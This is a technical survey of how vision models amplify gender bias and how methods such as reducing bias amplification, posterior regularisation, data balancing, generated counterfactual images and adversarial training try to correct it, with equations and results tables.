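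The loop is more likely to overshoot. In the cooking example, suppose a multiplier of 1.2 produces 25 men. That is three below the minimum, so the multiplier rises to 1.5. If that produces 31 men, three above the minimum, the multiplier falls back to 1.2. The share then alternates between 25%, which violates the constraint, and 31%, which doesn't. If the 212 activities do this at different times, they may never all be within their limits in the same round.

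Small numbers make the problem worse. If the model finds only five people cooking, the men's share can be 20% or 40% but nothing in between, and both are outside the limits. The activities also affect each other, because removing a photograph from one adds it to another.

### Later tests of RBA

*Towards Fairness in Visual Recognition* (Wang, Qinami and colleagues, 2019) compared RBA with a simpler correction on small pictures of ten kinds of object. Colour stood in for gender: for five kinds, 95% of the training pictures were in colour and the rest in greyscale, and for the other five it was the reverse. The test pictures were half colour and half greyscale, so RBA's target was an even split instead of the training ratio.

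The simpler correction, prior shift, takes the probability of each combination of object $y$ and colour type $d$ in an image $x$, and divides it by how common that combination was in training:

$$P_{\text{new}}(y,d \mid x) \propto \frac{P_{\text{train}}(y,d \mid x)}{P_{\text{train}}(y,d)}$$

This too amounts to a separate threshold for each kind of object, but the thresholds are calculated directly from the training counts, without iteration. It also works on one picture at a time, while RBA has to process the whole test set before it can give any answers.

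| Method | Bias | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.074 | 88.5 |
| RBA | 0.054 | 88.6 |
| Prior shift | 0.040 | 90.3 |

The bias column shows how far, on average, the predictions for each kind of object were from an even split. RBA's 0.054 is about what its margin of 0.05 allowed, so a smaller margin might have closed the gap in bias. The difference in accuracy is stronger evidence in favour of prior shift. Applying RBA after prior shift raised accuracy only from 90.3% to 90.4%. On real photographs of faces, where the task was to recognise attributes such as smiling, RBA did slightly worse than no correction, with a mean average precision of 73.6 against 74.7.

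Prior shift can't replace RBA in every case, though, because it only helps when the target ratios differ from those in the training data. If the aim is to reproduce the training ratios, the adjustment divides by the training frequencies and then multiplies by them again, which changes nothing. Any amplification caused by having to choose one gender would remain.

In *Men Also Do Laundry*, Dora Zhao and colleagues tried RBA with a ResNet-50 network whose final layer predicted gender along with the objects or activities. They kept the 2017 settings. The table shows averages over five training runs, with amplification scores multiplied by 100.

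| Dataset | Measure | No correction | RBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 2017 measure | −0.6 | 3.8 |
| COCO | Mean average precision | 53.4 | 50.7 |
| imSitu | 2017 measure | 2.5 | −1.4 |
| imSitu | Mean average precision | 67.1 | 54.7 |
| imSitu | Task-to-gender, combinations of labels | 20.6 | 40.7 |

RBA introduced amplification on COCO, where there had been none on average. On imSitu it removed the amplification, but precision fell by more than 12 points, compared with a drop of about a tenth of a point in accuracy in 2017. The measure in the last row uses absolute values, so it also rises when predictions move toward a more even split. The ordinary task-to-gender score for single labels fell from −0.3 to −6.2, which suggests that RBA overcorrected and that part of the rise to 40.7 reflects reduced skew.

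The step size may have contributed. The violation is a count of people, so ten times as many photographs produce ten times the adjustment. If there had been 1,000 cooks in the earlier example instead of 100, the first update would have raised the multiplier to 12, and the model would have labeled almost every cook a man. The step size has to suit both the number of photographs and the scale of the model's scores, so settings that worked for the 2017 CRF may not work for another model.

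The COCO result also shows the risk of correcting a model that has little to correct. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, found a similar risk outside image recognition, using separate thresholds for each group in areas such as lending and criminal justice. The thresholds reduced the gap between groups in 9 of the 14 cases where it was large, but widened it in 3 of the 4 where it was already small.

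### Correcting probabilities

RBA counts definite labels. Jia and colleagues wanted to correct the amplification that they had found in the CRF's probabilities, before the model selects an answer. They used posterior regularisation, which looks for the set of probabilities $q$ that meets the gender constraints while staying as close as possible to the model's own probabilities $p$. They measured closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The solution for each image is

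$$q^*(y^i,i)=\frac{p(y^i,i)\,e^{-\lambda\cdot\phi(y^i)}}{Z^i}$$

where $\phi$ records how much each description contributes to breaking the constraints, $\lambda$ holds the multipliers, and $Z^i$ makes the probabilities for the image add up to 1.

With a margin of 0.05, the contributions for cooking are the same as in RBA: $-0.72$ for a man and $0.28$ for a woman in the constraint against too few men. So a multiplier of 1.2 again raises the odds of "man" by a factor of 3.3. Unlike RBA, the method checks whether the correction is large enough by adding up probabilities instead of counting labels.

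Suppose the model assigns a photograph a 90% probability of showing a woman cooking and a 10% probability of showing a man cooking. The adjustment raises the man's probability to 27%. This adds 0.17 to the total for men, but the top prediction is still "woman", so RBA's count would not change.

Jia and colleagues used a margin of 0.05 to judge the results, but a stricter margin of 0.001 to calculate the correction. Mean amplification in the probabilities fell from 0.032 to −0.005, and the number of activities outside the 0.05 margin fell from 109 to 5. In the top predictions, amplification fell from 0.097 to 0.067. Accuracy fell only from 23.2% to 23.1%.

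Posterior regularisation cut violations from 109 to 5 while applying the same adjustment to every image, as RBA does. Ignoring the image therefore can't be why RBA left so many constraints violated. Probabilities change smoothly as a multiplier grows, so they can land inside the margin, whereas label counts jump and can miss it. The stricter margin and a better method of adjusting the multipliers probably helped too.

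Posterior regularisation is the better choice for a system that uses probabilities directly, for example to rank search results. For a system that outputs one label per photograph, it doesn't remove the amplification caused by having to choose a single label. The two methods' results for top predictions aren't directly comparable, because Jia and colleagues' model started with about twice as much amplification as the 2017 model.

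### Resetting one threshold

The 2017 COCO model predicted "man" too often, for 75.6% of the photographs instead of 71.2%. Wang and Russakovsky corrected this with one threshold for the whole dataset. They ranked the validation photographs by their score for "man" and set the threshold so that the proportion above it matched the proportion of men in the data. Then they applied it to the test photographs.

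Using a single number reduced the 2017 measure from 0.040 to 0.001. RBA had used two multipliers for each of 66 objects and reduced it only to 0.021. The comparison is a little unfair to RBA, because its margin allows some amplification, but the difference is still striking.

A rough calculation shows why. Suppose that over-predicting men by 4.4 percentage points raises the men's share by the same amount for every object. The 2017 measure counts this as amplification for the 86.6% of objects with a male majority in training, and as a reduction for the other 13.4%. The mean would be

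$$0.044 \times (0.866-0.134) \approx 0.032$$

which is most of the original 0.040. The COCO result is therefore weak evidence that the model exaggerated the associations of particular objects. Most of it could come from a general tendency to answer "man" too often.

That tendency is still a fault, since it mislabels women as men. It is also a kind of amplification, because men were already the majority. But it has a much simpler fix than the 2017 paper suggested, so anyone who finds amplification should check the overall gender ratio before correcting predictions for individual objects.

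The new threshold doesn't fix everything on COCO. It only changes labels from "man" to "woman", so it can't raise the men's share for any object. Knives, forks, spoons and ovens had already moved too far toward women, and the new threshold can only leave them unchanged or move them further. The mean can be 0.001 even when individual errors are large, because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

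Wang and Russakovsky set their own COCO model's thresholds in this way from the start, but its task-to-gender amplification still averaged 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points. The skew grew by 27 points for baseball gloves and shrank by 12 points for cups. The objects in a photograph were still distorting the model's gender predictions, even though the overall gender ratio was about right.

The imSitu result also still stands. Wang and Russakovsky tested the threshold only on COCO, and a single threshold couldn't have corrected the best-known imSitu examples. Predictions for cooking and serving shifted toward women while those for tuning shifted toward men, so a change that improved one set of predictions would have made the other worse. Correcting these examples requires a separate adjustment for each activity, or a better model.

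### When these corrections don't work

RBA, posterior regularisation and the single gender threshold all need a model that predicts gender. A model that lists only objects or activities may still be biased, but it has no gender label to adjust. A developer could set different thresholds for "cooking" in photographs of men and of women, but would need to know the gender of everyone photographed. Some models that do predict gender could avoid doing so, which would make correction unnecessary. Wang and Russakovsky point out that a captioning system could write "person" instead of "man" or "woman".

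RBA also needs a large batch of photographs with roughly the same gender ratios as the training data. Suppose someone applies it to 100 photographs from restaurant kitchens, where 70 of the cooks are men, and the model labels all of them correctly. RBA allows at most 38 men. Meeting that limit would mean changing 32 correct gender labels to wrong ones, or labeling some of the men as doing another activity. RBA can introduce errors even when the model is accurate, because it can't distinguish a real difference in gender ratios from an error in the predictions.

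Mathematically, a developer could calculate the multipliers once, on a validation set, and then apply them to new photographs one at a time. RBA could then be used in products that can't wait for a batch, and it would no longer force each new batch to match the training ratio. Zhao and colleagues recalculated the multipliers for each set of photographs, so their results don't show how well saved multipliers would work.

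Correcting the gender ratios doesn't remove the information about gender in the model's other outputs. Tianlu Wang and colleagues tested this by measuring leakage, which is how accurately a second classifier can guess gender from the predicted objects. They applied RBA to a CRF for COCO and compared it with adversarial training, which changes the model itself so that gender is harder to recover. F1 is a measure of accuracy that accounts for both missed and wrongly added objects.

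| Model | Leakage (%) | Amplification (points) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRF | 73.20 | 12.85 | 52.53 |
| CRF with RBA | 73.31 | 13.15 | 51.28 |
| CRF with adversarial training | 65.00 | 4.81 | 51.48 |

RBA left leakage essentially unchanged, with a difference well within the variation of the measurement. Amplification rose slightly, from 12.85 to 13.15, mostly because of the adjustment for lower accuracy. These scores probably overstate amplification, because the second classifier received more detail from the models than from the labels. That affects all three rows, so it doesn't explain why adversarial training helped and RBA didn't.

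One would expect this result because RBA changes the balance between "man" and "woman" for each object, but the network still extracts the same clues from the photograph. A newly trained classifier can learn to allow for a constant adjustment. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) also distinguishes between correcting a model's outputs and correcting what it has learned. In its experiments on tabular data about people, applying one correction during training and another afterwards generally gave results between those of the two methods used alone.

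## Changing the training data

Correcting a model's predictions doesn't change what it learned from its training photographs. Changing the photographs should get closer to the source of the bias, because a dataset that shows men and women equally often with every activity and object has no skew in its labels for the model to amplify. Balancing the data usually makes a model's output less skewed, but the output often stays more skewed than the balanced labels.

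### Removing photographs

For the 2019 study that introduced leakage as a measure, Tianlu Wang and colleagues balanced both datasets by deleting photographs. They set a limit $\alpha$ on the ratio between the number of men and the number of women who appear with each label $y$:

$$\frac{1}{\alpha} < \frac{\#(\text{men},y)}{\#(\text{women},y)} < \alpha$$

With $\alpha = 2$, no label may appear more than twice as often with one gender as with the other, and lowering $\alpha$ toward 1 brings the two counts closer to equal.

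Balancing imSitu is simple because each photograph has only one activity. If 200 cooking photographs show women and 100 show men, deleting 100 of the photographs of women balances the activity. COCO is harder because deleting a photograph of a woman with a fork may also remove a cup and a dining table, which upsets the balance of those objects. Wang and colleagues therefore worked through the objects one at a time, deleting photographs that contained few objects, and repeated the process until every object met the limit. They could not balance the data exactly, but they reduced the ratio to 1.08.

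They then trained networks that predict objects or activities but not gender. The table shows leakage from the true labels and from the model's output (50% is chance), and amplification after adjusting for accuracy.

| Dataset | Limit α | Photographs | Dataset leakage | Model leakage | Amplification | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | None | 22,826 | 67.72 | 70.46 | 9.93 | 53.75 |
| COCO | 3 | 17,474 | 62.00 | 67.78 | 10.28 | 52.60 |
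| COCO | 2 | 15,473 | 56.77 | 64.45 | 9.73 | 51.95 |
| COCO | 1 | 6,156 | 53.15 | 63.22 | 10.37 | 42.89 |
| imSitu | None | 24,301 | 68.26 | 76.93 | 20.47 | 40.11 |
| imSitu | 3 | 21,143 | 68.11 | 75.79 | 19.81 | 37.64 |
| imSitu | 2 | 19,149 | 68.15 | 75.46 | 19.72 | 36.41 |
| imSitu | 1 | 14,684 | 53.99 | 74.83 | 21.63 | 33.94 |

The strictest limit made the labels almost useless for guessing gender, but amplification rose slightly on both datasets. Wang and colleagues conclude that balancing doesn't meaningfully reduce amplification.

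Balancing the data reduced model leakage on COCO from 70.46 to 63.22, about a third of the way to chance. Amplification stayed the same because leakage from the labels fell by about as much. Someone who cares how much a model's output reveals about gender would still count this as progress. On imSitu, model leakage fell by only two points.

The fully balanced COCO set is also a poor test, because it has 6,156 photographs instead of 22,826, and F1 fell by 11 points. A model that has seen too few forks to recognise one may rely more on the rest of the scene. The best control would be a random sample of 6,156 photographs with the original skew, which the paper doesn't report, but the row for $\alpha = 2$ is a good substitute. That version kept two thirds of the photographs and lost less than two points of F1, while dataset leakage fell by 11 points. Amplification was 9.73, almost the same as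 without balancing, so a shortage of data is unlikely to be the main reason that amplification persisted.

The leakage measure is a bigger worry. The second classifier got more detail from the model than from the labels, so the model's yes-or-no answers could have improved even though ten points remained.

### Clues that nobody labelled

Wang and colleagues think amplification persists because of things in the photographs that have no label. COCO labels only 80 kinds of object, and the rest can't be balanced by counting labels. For example, suppose a dataset shows equal numbers of men and women cooking, and many of the cooking photographs include a child. A model may learn to associate children with cooking. If children appear with women more often than with men across the whole dataset, the model may then predict cooking more often for women.

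A training set might contain 100 photographs of men and 100 of women, none of whom are cooking. A child appears in 10 of the men's photographs and 30 of the women's. If the model wrongly labels half of the photographs with children as cooking, it makes this mistake for 5 men and 15 women. The mistake is three times as common for women, even though the training labels for cooking were balanced between men and women.

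This explanation is plausible, but the paper doesn't test it by labelling the children and balancing them too. A similar problem arises even with labels that do exist. Dora Zhao and colleagues balanced COCO and imSitu by oversampling. They repeated photographs of the under-represented gender, instead of deleting the others, until the men's share for each individual label was between 47.5% and 52.5%.

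Combinations of labels remained skewed. Suppose oversampling produces 100 men and 100 women unloading something, but 80 of the women are indoors and 80 of the men are outdoors. Unloading is balanced by gender, and indoor scenes can be too if other activities make up the difference. But 80% of the people unloading something indoors are women, and a model can learn that association.

After this balancing, the gender shares of single labels in imSitu differed between the training data and the predictions by an average of 1.3 percentage points, compared with 18.0 points for combinations of two labels. In COCO, the average difference was 5.5 points for single objects and 22.3 for combinations. These averages include changes in both directions, and on COCO most of the change was toward a more even split. But a share can only become more even if it was uneven in the training data, so the result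 still confirms that balancing single labels leaves combinations unbalanced.

Balancing every combination isn't realistic. The 52 objects in this experiment form 1,326 pairs and 22,100 groups of three, and most of those rarely or never appear together in a photograph.

Oversampling can still be useful. In a separate comparison on imSitu, Zhao and colleagues found that with oversampling, bias on the 2017 measure fell by an average of 4.5 percentage points instead of growing by 2.5. Mean average precision fell by less than one point, because no photographs were lost. On COCO, the unbalanced model showed no amplification on average (−0.6), but oversampling produced a small amount (1.1) and lowered precision by about two points. The score for combinations barely changed on either dataset, falling from 37.5 to 35.8 on imSitu and from 14.5 to 14.0 on COCO.

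### Hiding the people

Another approach is to keep the photographs but remove the evidence of gender. Hiding whether a cook is a man or a woman, for example, would seem to keep a model from associating cooking with either gender. Wang and colleagues tried this on both datasets by blurring or blacking out faces and people. COCO includes the exact outline of each person, so they could black out only the person, but for imSitu they had to use rectangles.

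| Change to the photographs | COCO amplification | COCO F1 | imSitu amplification | imSitu F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.93 | 53.75 | 20.47 | 40.11 |
| Black out faces | 9.29 | 51.81 | 19.78 | 37.29 |
| Blur people | 8.20 | 50.26 | – | – |
| Black out people's outlines | 5.96 | 48.72 | – | – |
| Black out rectangles around people | 5.29 | 41.81 | 10.08 | 22.75 |

Hiding faces lowers F1 by two or three points and barely reduces amplification, because clothes, hair, posture and surroundings such as a kitchen are still visible. Hiding whole people with rectangles roughly halves amplification but severely reduces accuracy. F1 falls by 17 points on imSitu, which is unsurprising when the task is to recognise what the person is doing. The rectangles also cover whatever people are holding.

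Part of the reduction in amplification may come from making the model less accurate. For comparison, Wang and colleagues added random noise to the original model's internal features, which lowers both accuracy and amplification. Blurring and blacking out did not consistently give a better trade-off between the two than adding noise did.

A picture still contains plenty of information about a person's gender after the person is removed. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* measured how much by training classifiers to predict gender from altered COCO photographs. Random guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

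| What the classifier received | AUC (%) |
|---|---|
| The whole photograph | 93.4 |
| The person on a black background | 92.7 |
| The background, with the person's outline blacked out | 79.6 |
| A list of the labelled objects | 75.4 |
| A white silhouette of the person on black | 74.8 |
| The positions of 17 points on the body | 64.8 |
| The same points, centred and scaled to one size | 58.0 |
| A white rectangle showing the person's size and place | 58.0 |
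| The centre of that rectangle | 51.5 |

A mask that follows a person's outline still reveals their shape, which is why the third row is higher than the 70.8% that the same study found with a solid rectangle. The figures that the classifier scored as most male were small and active, such as someone playing a sport, while those it scored as most female were larger and standing still. Average colour is also a clue, probably because many of the men are on grassy sports fields and many of the women are in close-ups.

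Removing the objects most closely linked to gender doesn't solve the problem either. Predicting gender from a list of just ten randomly chosen objects still gave an AUC of 58.0%, and using 30 gave 66.8%. The clues also appear outside COCO, since a classifier trained on COCO photographs with the people hidden reached 60.7% on OpenImages.

The study concludes that removing gender clues from a set of photographs is largely infeasible, because many of the clues are objects that the model is supposed to recognise. The measurements support this well. They show that a model could use these clues but, as the paper acknowledges, they don't show that a model trained to recognise objects does.

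A second argument in the paper is weaker. The paper examined a network trained to erase clues to gender from COCO photographs and found that 76.8% of the erased pixels were background. This doesn't show that the network mostly missed the people, because erasing pixels at random would take an even larger share from the background. People labelled female cover about 18% of a COCO photograph on average, and people labelled male about 13%. The network seems to have targeted people somewhat, while also erasing about a fifth of the background.

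### Generating a man and a woman for each scene

Image generators can avoid both problems. If every scene appears once with a man and once with a woman, the kitchen, the lighting and any unlabelled children are the same for both, so these clues are balanced without anyone having to list them.

Smith, Farinha and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing the Picture*, built such pairs to test models, not to train them. They took COCO photographs of a single person, cut out the rectangle around the person and edited it with InstructPix2Pix, a model that follows written instructions. Typical instructions were to turn the person into a man or a woman. They then pasted the edited rectangle back into the photograph.

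Many of the edits were poor, so the researchers made 16 for each photograph and filtered them automatically. An edit passed if enough of the images most similar to it were real photographs and enough showed the intended gender. Only 3,973 of the 11,541 photographs had both an acceptable version with a man and one with a woman. A separate model recognised the intended gender in 95.5% of the final images, compared with 83.9% before filtering.

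Smith and colleagues used these images to test versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. They searched with captions that didn't mention gender and measured how far the gender ratio of the top 25 results departed from that of the whole collection. The original CLIP scored 0.27 on the unedited photographs and 0.23 on the edited pairs, which had matched backgrounds. They conclude that a significant part of the bias reported for such models may come from the backgrounds. A model that returns images at random scores about 0.14, so the drop is roughly a third of the original score above chance.

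Hirota, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *Resampled Datasets Are Not Enough*, used the same idea for training. They masked the largest person in each COCO photograph and had a generator fill the gap according to the caption, once with "man" in it and once with "woman". A second large person got the same treatment. For each gender they made 30 versions and kept the one that ranked best on three tests:

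- how well it matched the caption
- how well it preserved the objects in the original
- how close its colours were to the original when both images were shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels

They built two training sets, one containing only generated people and one that paired each real photograph with a generated version with the other gender. The table gives results for the ResNet-50 network on real test photographs. The ratio compares how often the model predicts each gender when the people are hidden, with 1 meaning equally often. Leakage here is the difference between model leakage and dataset leakage. It is calculated slightly differently than in the 2019 study, so the two sets of numbers aren't comparable.

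| Training data | Mean average precision | Ratio | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 66.4 | 6.3 | 13.4 |
| Balanced by deleting | 58.3 | 2.0 | 12.2 |
| Balanced by repeating | 62.6 | 3.8 | 9.7 |
| Real photographs plus generated counterparts | 66.9 | 4.6 | 8.1 |
| Generated people only | 66.0 | 1.1 | 7.5 |

Training on images with generated people cut leakage by almost half and lowered precision by less than half a point, a much better result than either form of balancing achieved. Results were similar with two larger test networks.

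The leakage result is better evidence than the ratio of 1.1 that the model associates objects with gender less strongly. A model trained on equal numbers of men and women is less likely to favour "man" when no person is visible. A ratio near 1 could also come from a model that predicts "man" for every baseball glove and "woman" for every cup.

The set that mixed real and generated images had a ratio of 4.6 because a model could learn to associate the generator's slight flaws with women. Men outnumber women in COCO, so most of the generated counterparts were women. To test this explanation, Hirota and colleagues regenerated random body parts, such as a hand, in the test photographs without changing anyone's gender. The true ratio was 2.3 men for each woman. The model trained on the mixture predicted 3.7 men for each woman in the original photographs but only 1.5 in the altered ones. The ratio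 for the model trained only on generated people barely changed, from 1.9 to 1.8.

The generated images also aren't as faithful to the originals as they're meant to be. Paid workers who compared the two judged the objects in or near the person's hands to be similar in only 57% of cases with the filters and 9% without them. Everything outside the mask is the same for men and women, but a generator could put stereotypical clothes or objects inside it.

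*Freeze and Reveal* (2025) applied gender swaps to models that handle both images and text. It used counterfactual data augmentation, which adds copies of examples with the gender changed, and reduced the gender gap on the VisoGender test by 6%. Choosing examples by how stereotypical they were required only a third of the data, but reduced the gap by 3%.

### Data from the web

COCO and imSitu are tiny by current standards. Deleting some images from a dataset of hundreds of millions does little harm, so the main practical objection to balancing mostly disappears. There is also good evidence that the contents of such a dataset strongly influence a model's bias.

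Girrbach and colleagues used their gender labels for LAION-400M to compare the dataset with models trained on it or on similar data. They took over 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". For each word, they calculated the share of women in the matching pictures and compared it with how strongly CLIP associated the word with women or men. They also generated pictures for each word with Stable Diffusion and counted the women.

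A straight line through these points accounted for 57% to 71% of the variation in CLIP's bias, depending on the test images, and for about 64% in Stable Diffusion. Girrbach and colleagues summarise this as 60–70% of the models' gender bias being predictable from the data. The data can therefore be used to predict which words a model is likely to be biased about. But they did not retrain any model on balanced data, so we don't know whether balancing it would remove 60–70% of the bias. The percentages also don't measure whether the models amplified bias, since a model that doubled every skew in its data would still produce a perfectly straight line.

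In *CLIP the Bias* (2024), Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues trained more than 150 models on WebLI, a Google collection of image-text pairs, with and without balancing the data. Most of the models trained on a billion examples. They distinguished two kinds of bias. Representation bias is a preference for one gender overall, such as a tendency to favour "man" for a picture with nobody in it. Association bias is a link between a gender and an occupation.

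Their algorithm gives each example a weight $q$ between 0 and 1 and keeps it with that probability. If $s$ is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, $\pi$ is the desired share of women, and $y$ is 1 when the example shows a given occupation, the weights have to satisfy

$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}[q\,(s-\pi)]\,\right| \le \epsilon_R \qquad \left|\,\mathbb{E}[q\,(s-\pi)\,y]\,\right| \le \epsilon_D$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset and the two $\epsilon$ are small tolerances. The first condition balances the genders overall and the second balances each occupation. Suppose 80 women and 20 men appear as nurses and $\pi$ is 0.5. Each woman contributes $+0.5q$ to the second condition and each man $-0.5q$. A weight of 0.25 for the women and 1 for the men makes the total zero, which leaves about 20 of each. Some conditions may conflict, so the algorithm treats a violation as a cost instead of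 forbidding it.

Balancing removed only about 10% of the examples and reduced both kinds of bias. The clearest figures come from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, which the researchers trained on 10 billion examples. They showed it random pictures of a man and a woman and asked which person had a particular occupation. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between how often it chose the man and the woman, for the occupation where that difference was largest.

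| Test pictures | Without balancing | With balancing |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 |

The gap shrank by between 12% and 28%, so most of it remained. This is closer to the 2019 result than the papers' different tones suggest. In both papers, balancing the data reduced the bias in the model's output, but a good deal remained that was no longer in the labels.

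Alabdulmohsin and colleagues expected that models could still pick up bias from unlabelled clues. A model might connect pilots with men, for example, because cockpits look like machines and machines appear with men in other images. So they also balanced gender against a list of related words, including "computer" and "briefcase". This reduced representation bias further but left more association bias than balancing gender against occupations alone did, probably because the additional conditions conflicted with the original ones.

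Representation bias depended mostly on the last data the model was trained on, so balancing the data in the final 10% of training was enough to correct it. Association bias changed gradually with the amount of balanced training, whether that came first or last. A brief round of extra training on balanced data is therefore unlikely to remove a model's association between nurses and women.

With lightly filtered data, balancing the data made models better at classifying images but worse at matching photographs with captions. The balancing had removed pictures of people, which are rare in the classification tests but common in the matching tests. With better-filtered data and SigLIP, accuracy rose slightly on every test reported, for example from 77.0% to 77.5% on ImageNet.

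Google DeepMind has since used the method in a released model. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025), in *SigLIP 2*, applied it to the 10 billion images of WebLI and report improved fairness. They also changed the training method and the mix of languages, so the improvement can't be attributed to balancing alone. But their work shows that balancing is practical at this scale and compatible with a strong model.

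### When balancing is enough

Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, worked out conditions under which balancing succeeds. They studied joint balancing, which gives each combination of a label $y$ and a group $z$ the weight

$$\frac{P(y)\,P(z)}{P(y,z)}$$

Suppose a dataset has 50 men and 50 women, and 10 of the men and 20 of the women are cooking. If cooking and gender were unrelated, 15 men and 15 women would be cooking. Each man who is cooking therefore gets a weight of 1.5, and each woman who is cooking gets a weight of 0.75.

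To apply their conditions, divide a photograph into the activity's own signs, such as a pan on a lit stove, and everything else. Balancing is enough if two things are true:

- Among photographs of one gender, everything else is unrelated to the activity and its signs.
- Among photographs of one activity, the activity's own signs are unrelated to gender.

The best possible model for the balanced data will then rely only on signs of the activity itself, and its error rate won't depend on how closely gender and activity are linked in new photographs. Unlabelled children violate the first condition, because a woman with a child in the picture is more likely to be cooking than a woman without one. Aprons also violate it if women wear them to cook and men don't.

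Schrouff and colleagues demonstrated this with handwritten digits. Each model had to decide whether a digit was small or large, and a band of red or blue noise at the top of the image stood in for gender. They tested every model on images where the color of the band was unrelated to the size of the digit. The last column gives accuracy on the combination of color and digit size where the model did worst.

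| Training data | Accuracy (%) | Worst combination (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Colour linked to the number, no balancing | 71.7 | 38.0 |
| The same link, balanced | 88.0 | 83.6 |
| Balanced, but with a second clue linked to both | 64.7 | 55.5 |
| Balanced, but with a colour that depends on both group and number | 67.2 | 0.0 |

Balancing worked very well when colour was the only problem. The model still failed with balanced labels in the third row, which is like the case of the children, and in the fourth, which is like the case of the aprons.

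Balancing can also interfere with other remedies, such as the common one of adding a training penalty that discourages predictions from depending on the group. Schrouff and colleagues tried this penalty on a model that predicts whether readers rated a review helpful, using altered spellings of common words as the group. The penalty made accuracy steady across test sets with different links between group and rating when the model was trained on the original data, but a moderate penalty made accuracy less steady when the training data was balanced. In this task the text determines the rating, and selecting reviews to separate the rating from the group creates a new link between the group and the parts of the text that help predict the rating. The penalty then makes the model discard some of that useful information.

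In photographs, the activity determines what the picture looks like, and the two remedies are usually compatible unless there is a second, unlabelled clue. In the digit experiment, adding the penalty with such a clue present reduced accuracy on the worst combination to chance.

Researchers can rarely check these conditions directly in photographs, but the way a model fails can help identify the cause. Schrouff and colleagues tested this with a network that detects blond hair in pictures of celebrities, where about half of the women but only 7% of the men are blond. Balancing the training data raised accuracy on the worst combination of hair colour and gender from 31% to 67%, while overall accuracy was 84%. To see whether the network had learned poor features, they started from one already trained on a large image collection. Accuracy on the worst combination rose to 73%, but the difference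 in error rates between the genders hardly changed. When they trained on the original data with a penalty, accuracy on the worst combination fell to 15%. This may be a second clue to the cause, but only a weak one, because the result varied widely between runs.

### A procedure for balancing

1. Measure the model on held-out photographs before changing anything. For each activity or object, record the gap between men's and women's rates in the true labels and in the predictions. Leave these photographs unbalanced.
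2. Balance the training data for each label, and for pairs of labels that are common enough to count reliably. Delete photographs if this removes only a small part of the data. Otherwise, repeat photographs or give them different weights.
3. If you add generated people, generate both the man and the woman for each scene. Check a sample by eye for changes in what they wear and hold.
4. Count again. A simple classifier should now be right only about half the time when it guesses gender from the labels alone. Check pairs of labels too.
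5. Train several models on the balanced data. If balancing removed many photographs, also train several on random samples of the same size with the original skew.
6. Repeat the measurements from the first step and compare accuracy for each combination of label and gender. Don't rely on the 2017 measure or the directional measure with the balanced labels as the standard, because both can be zero even when the model favours one gender.

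The clearest sign that balancing has failed is that gender can be inferred from the model's yes-or-no predictions but not from the balanced training labels. Researchers can look for the unlabelled clue by examining the photographs where the model wrongly predicts an activity for one gender and finding what they share. If many of them include children, researchers can label the children and balance the data again.

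If the gaps close for single labels but not for pairs, the next step is to balance the pairs that matter most for the model's intended use. If accuracy falls just as far with the random samples, the problem is a lack of data, and repeating photographs should work better than deleting them. If regenerating a hand in the test photographs changes the predicted gender, the model has learned to recognise the generator's flaws.

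## Changing how the model is trained

Balancing the data does not remove clues to gender that nobody has labelled. Changing the training procedure can reduce a model's reliance on these clues without anyone having to list them, because the procedure can penalise the model for carrying information about gender in any form. The best-known methods roughly halve the measured bias, with a small loss of accuracy. None of them removes gender information from a model completely, and one seems to have improved the gendered words in captions while making other words worse.

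### Training against a critic

Tianlu Wang and colleagues used adversarial training, which sets two networks against each other. One is the ordinary model that predicts objects or activities. The other, called the critic, receives the model's internal features (the numbers that one of its layers computes from a photograph) and learns to predict the person's gender from them. The model trains to minimise

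$$L_p=\sum_i\left[L\big(p(X_i),Y_i\big)-\lambda\,L_c\big(c(h_i),g_i\big)\right]$$

The first term is the model's error on the task, where $p(X_i)$ is its prediction for photograph $X_i$ and $Y_i$ is the true label. The second is the critic's error when it predicts the gender $g_i$ from the features $h_i$. Because of the minus sign, the model's loss goes down when the critic does worse.

The weight $\lambda$ sets how much task performance can be lost in exchange for hiding gender. A critic that gives the right gender a probability of 90% has an error of about 0.11, and one that can only guess has an error of 0.69. With $\lambda = 1$, reducing the first critic to guessing therefore offsets up to 0.58 of extra error on the task. With $\lambda = 0.1$ it offsets up to 0.058, and $\lambda = 0$ is ordinary training.

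Wang and colleagues first trained the model normally, then trained the critic until it could predict gender, and then trained the two against each other. They tried applying the critic to the image itself, using an extra network to mask parts of the picture, and to each of two later layers of a ResNet-50. In the table, leakage and amplification are in percentage points, and the last row is for models trained with a critic on the balanced datasets.

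| Training | COCO leakage | COCO amplification | COCO F1 | imSitu leakage | imSitu amplification | imSitu F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.46 | 9.93 | 53.75 | 76.93 | 20.47 | 40.11 |
| Critic on the image | 68.49 | 8.02 | 52.82 | 71.32 | 15.49 | 36.88 |
| Critic on the fourth block | 66.66 | 6.54 | 51.08 | 72.39 | 16.24 | 38.35 |
| Critic on the last block | 64.92 | 4.57 | 52.54 | 62.65 | 6.63 | 37.85 |
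| Balanced data, no critic | 63.22 | 10.37 | 42.89 | 74.83 | 21.63 | 33.94 |
| Balanced data, critic on the last block | 54.91 | 2.51 | 38.98 | 57.49 | 4.64 | 30.37 |

Placing the critic on the last block reduced amplification by 54% on COCO and 68% on imSitu, while F1 fell by 1.21 and 2.26 points. This was a much better trade-off than blacking people out, and no single object or activity accounted for most of the loss in F1. It was also the only approach that consistently did better than adding random noise to the model's features.

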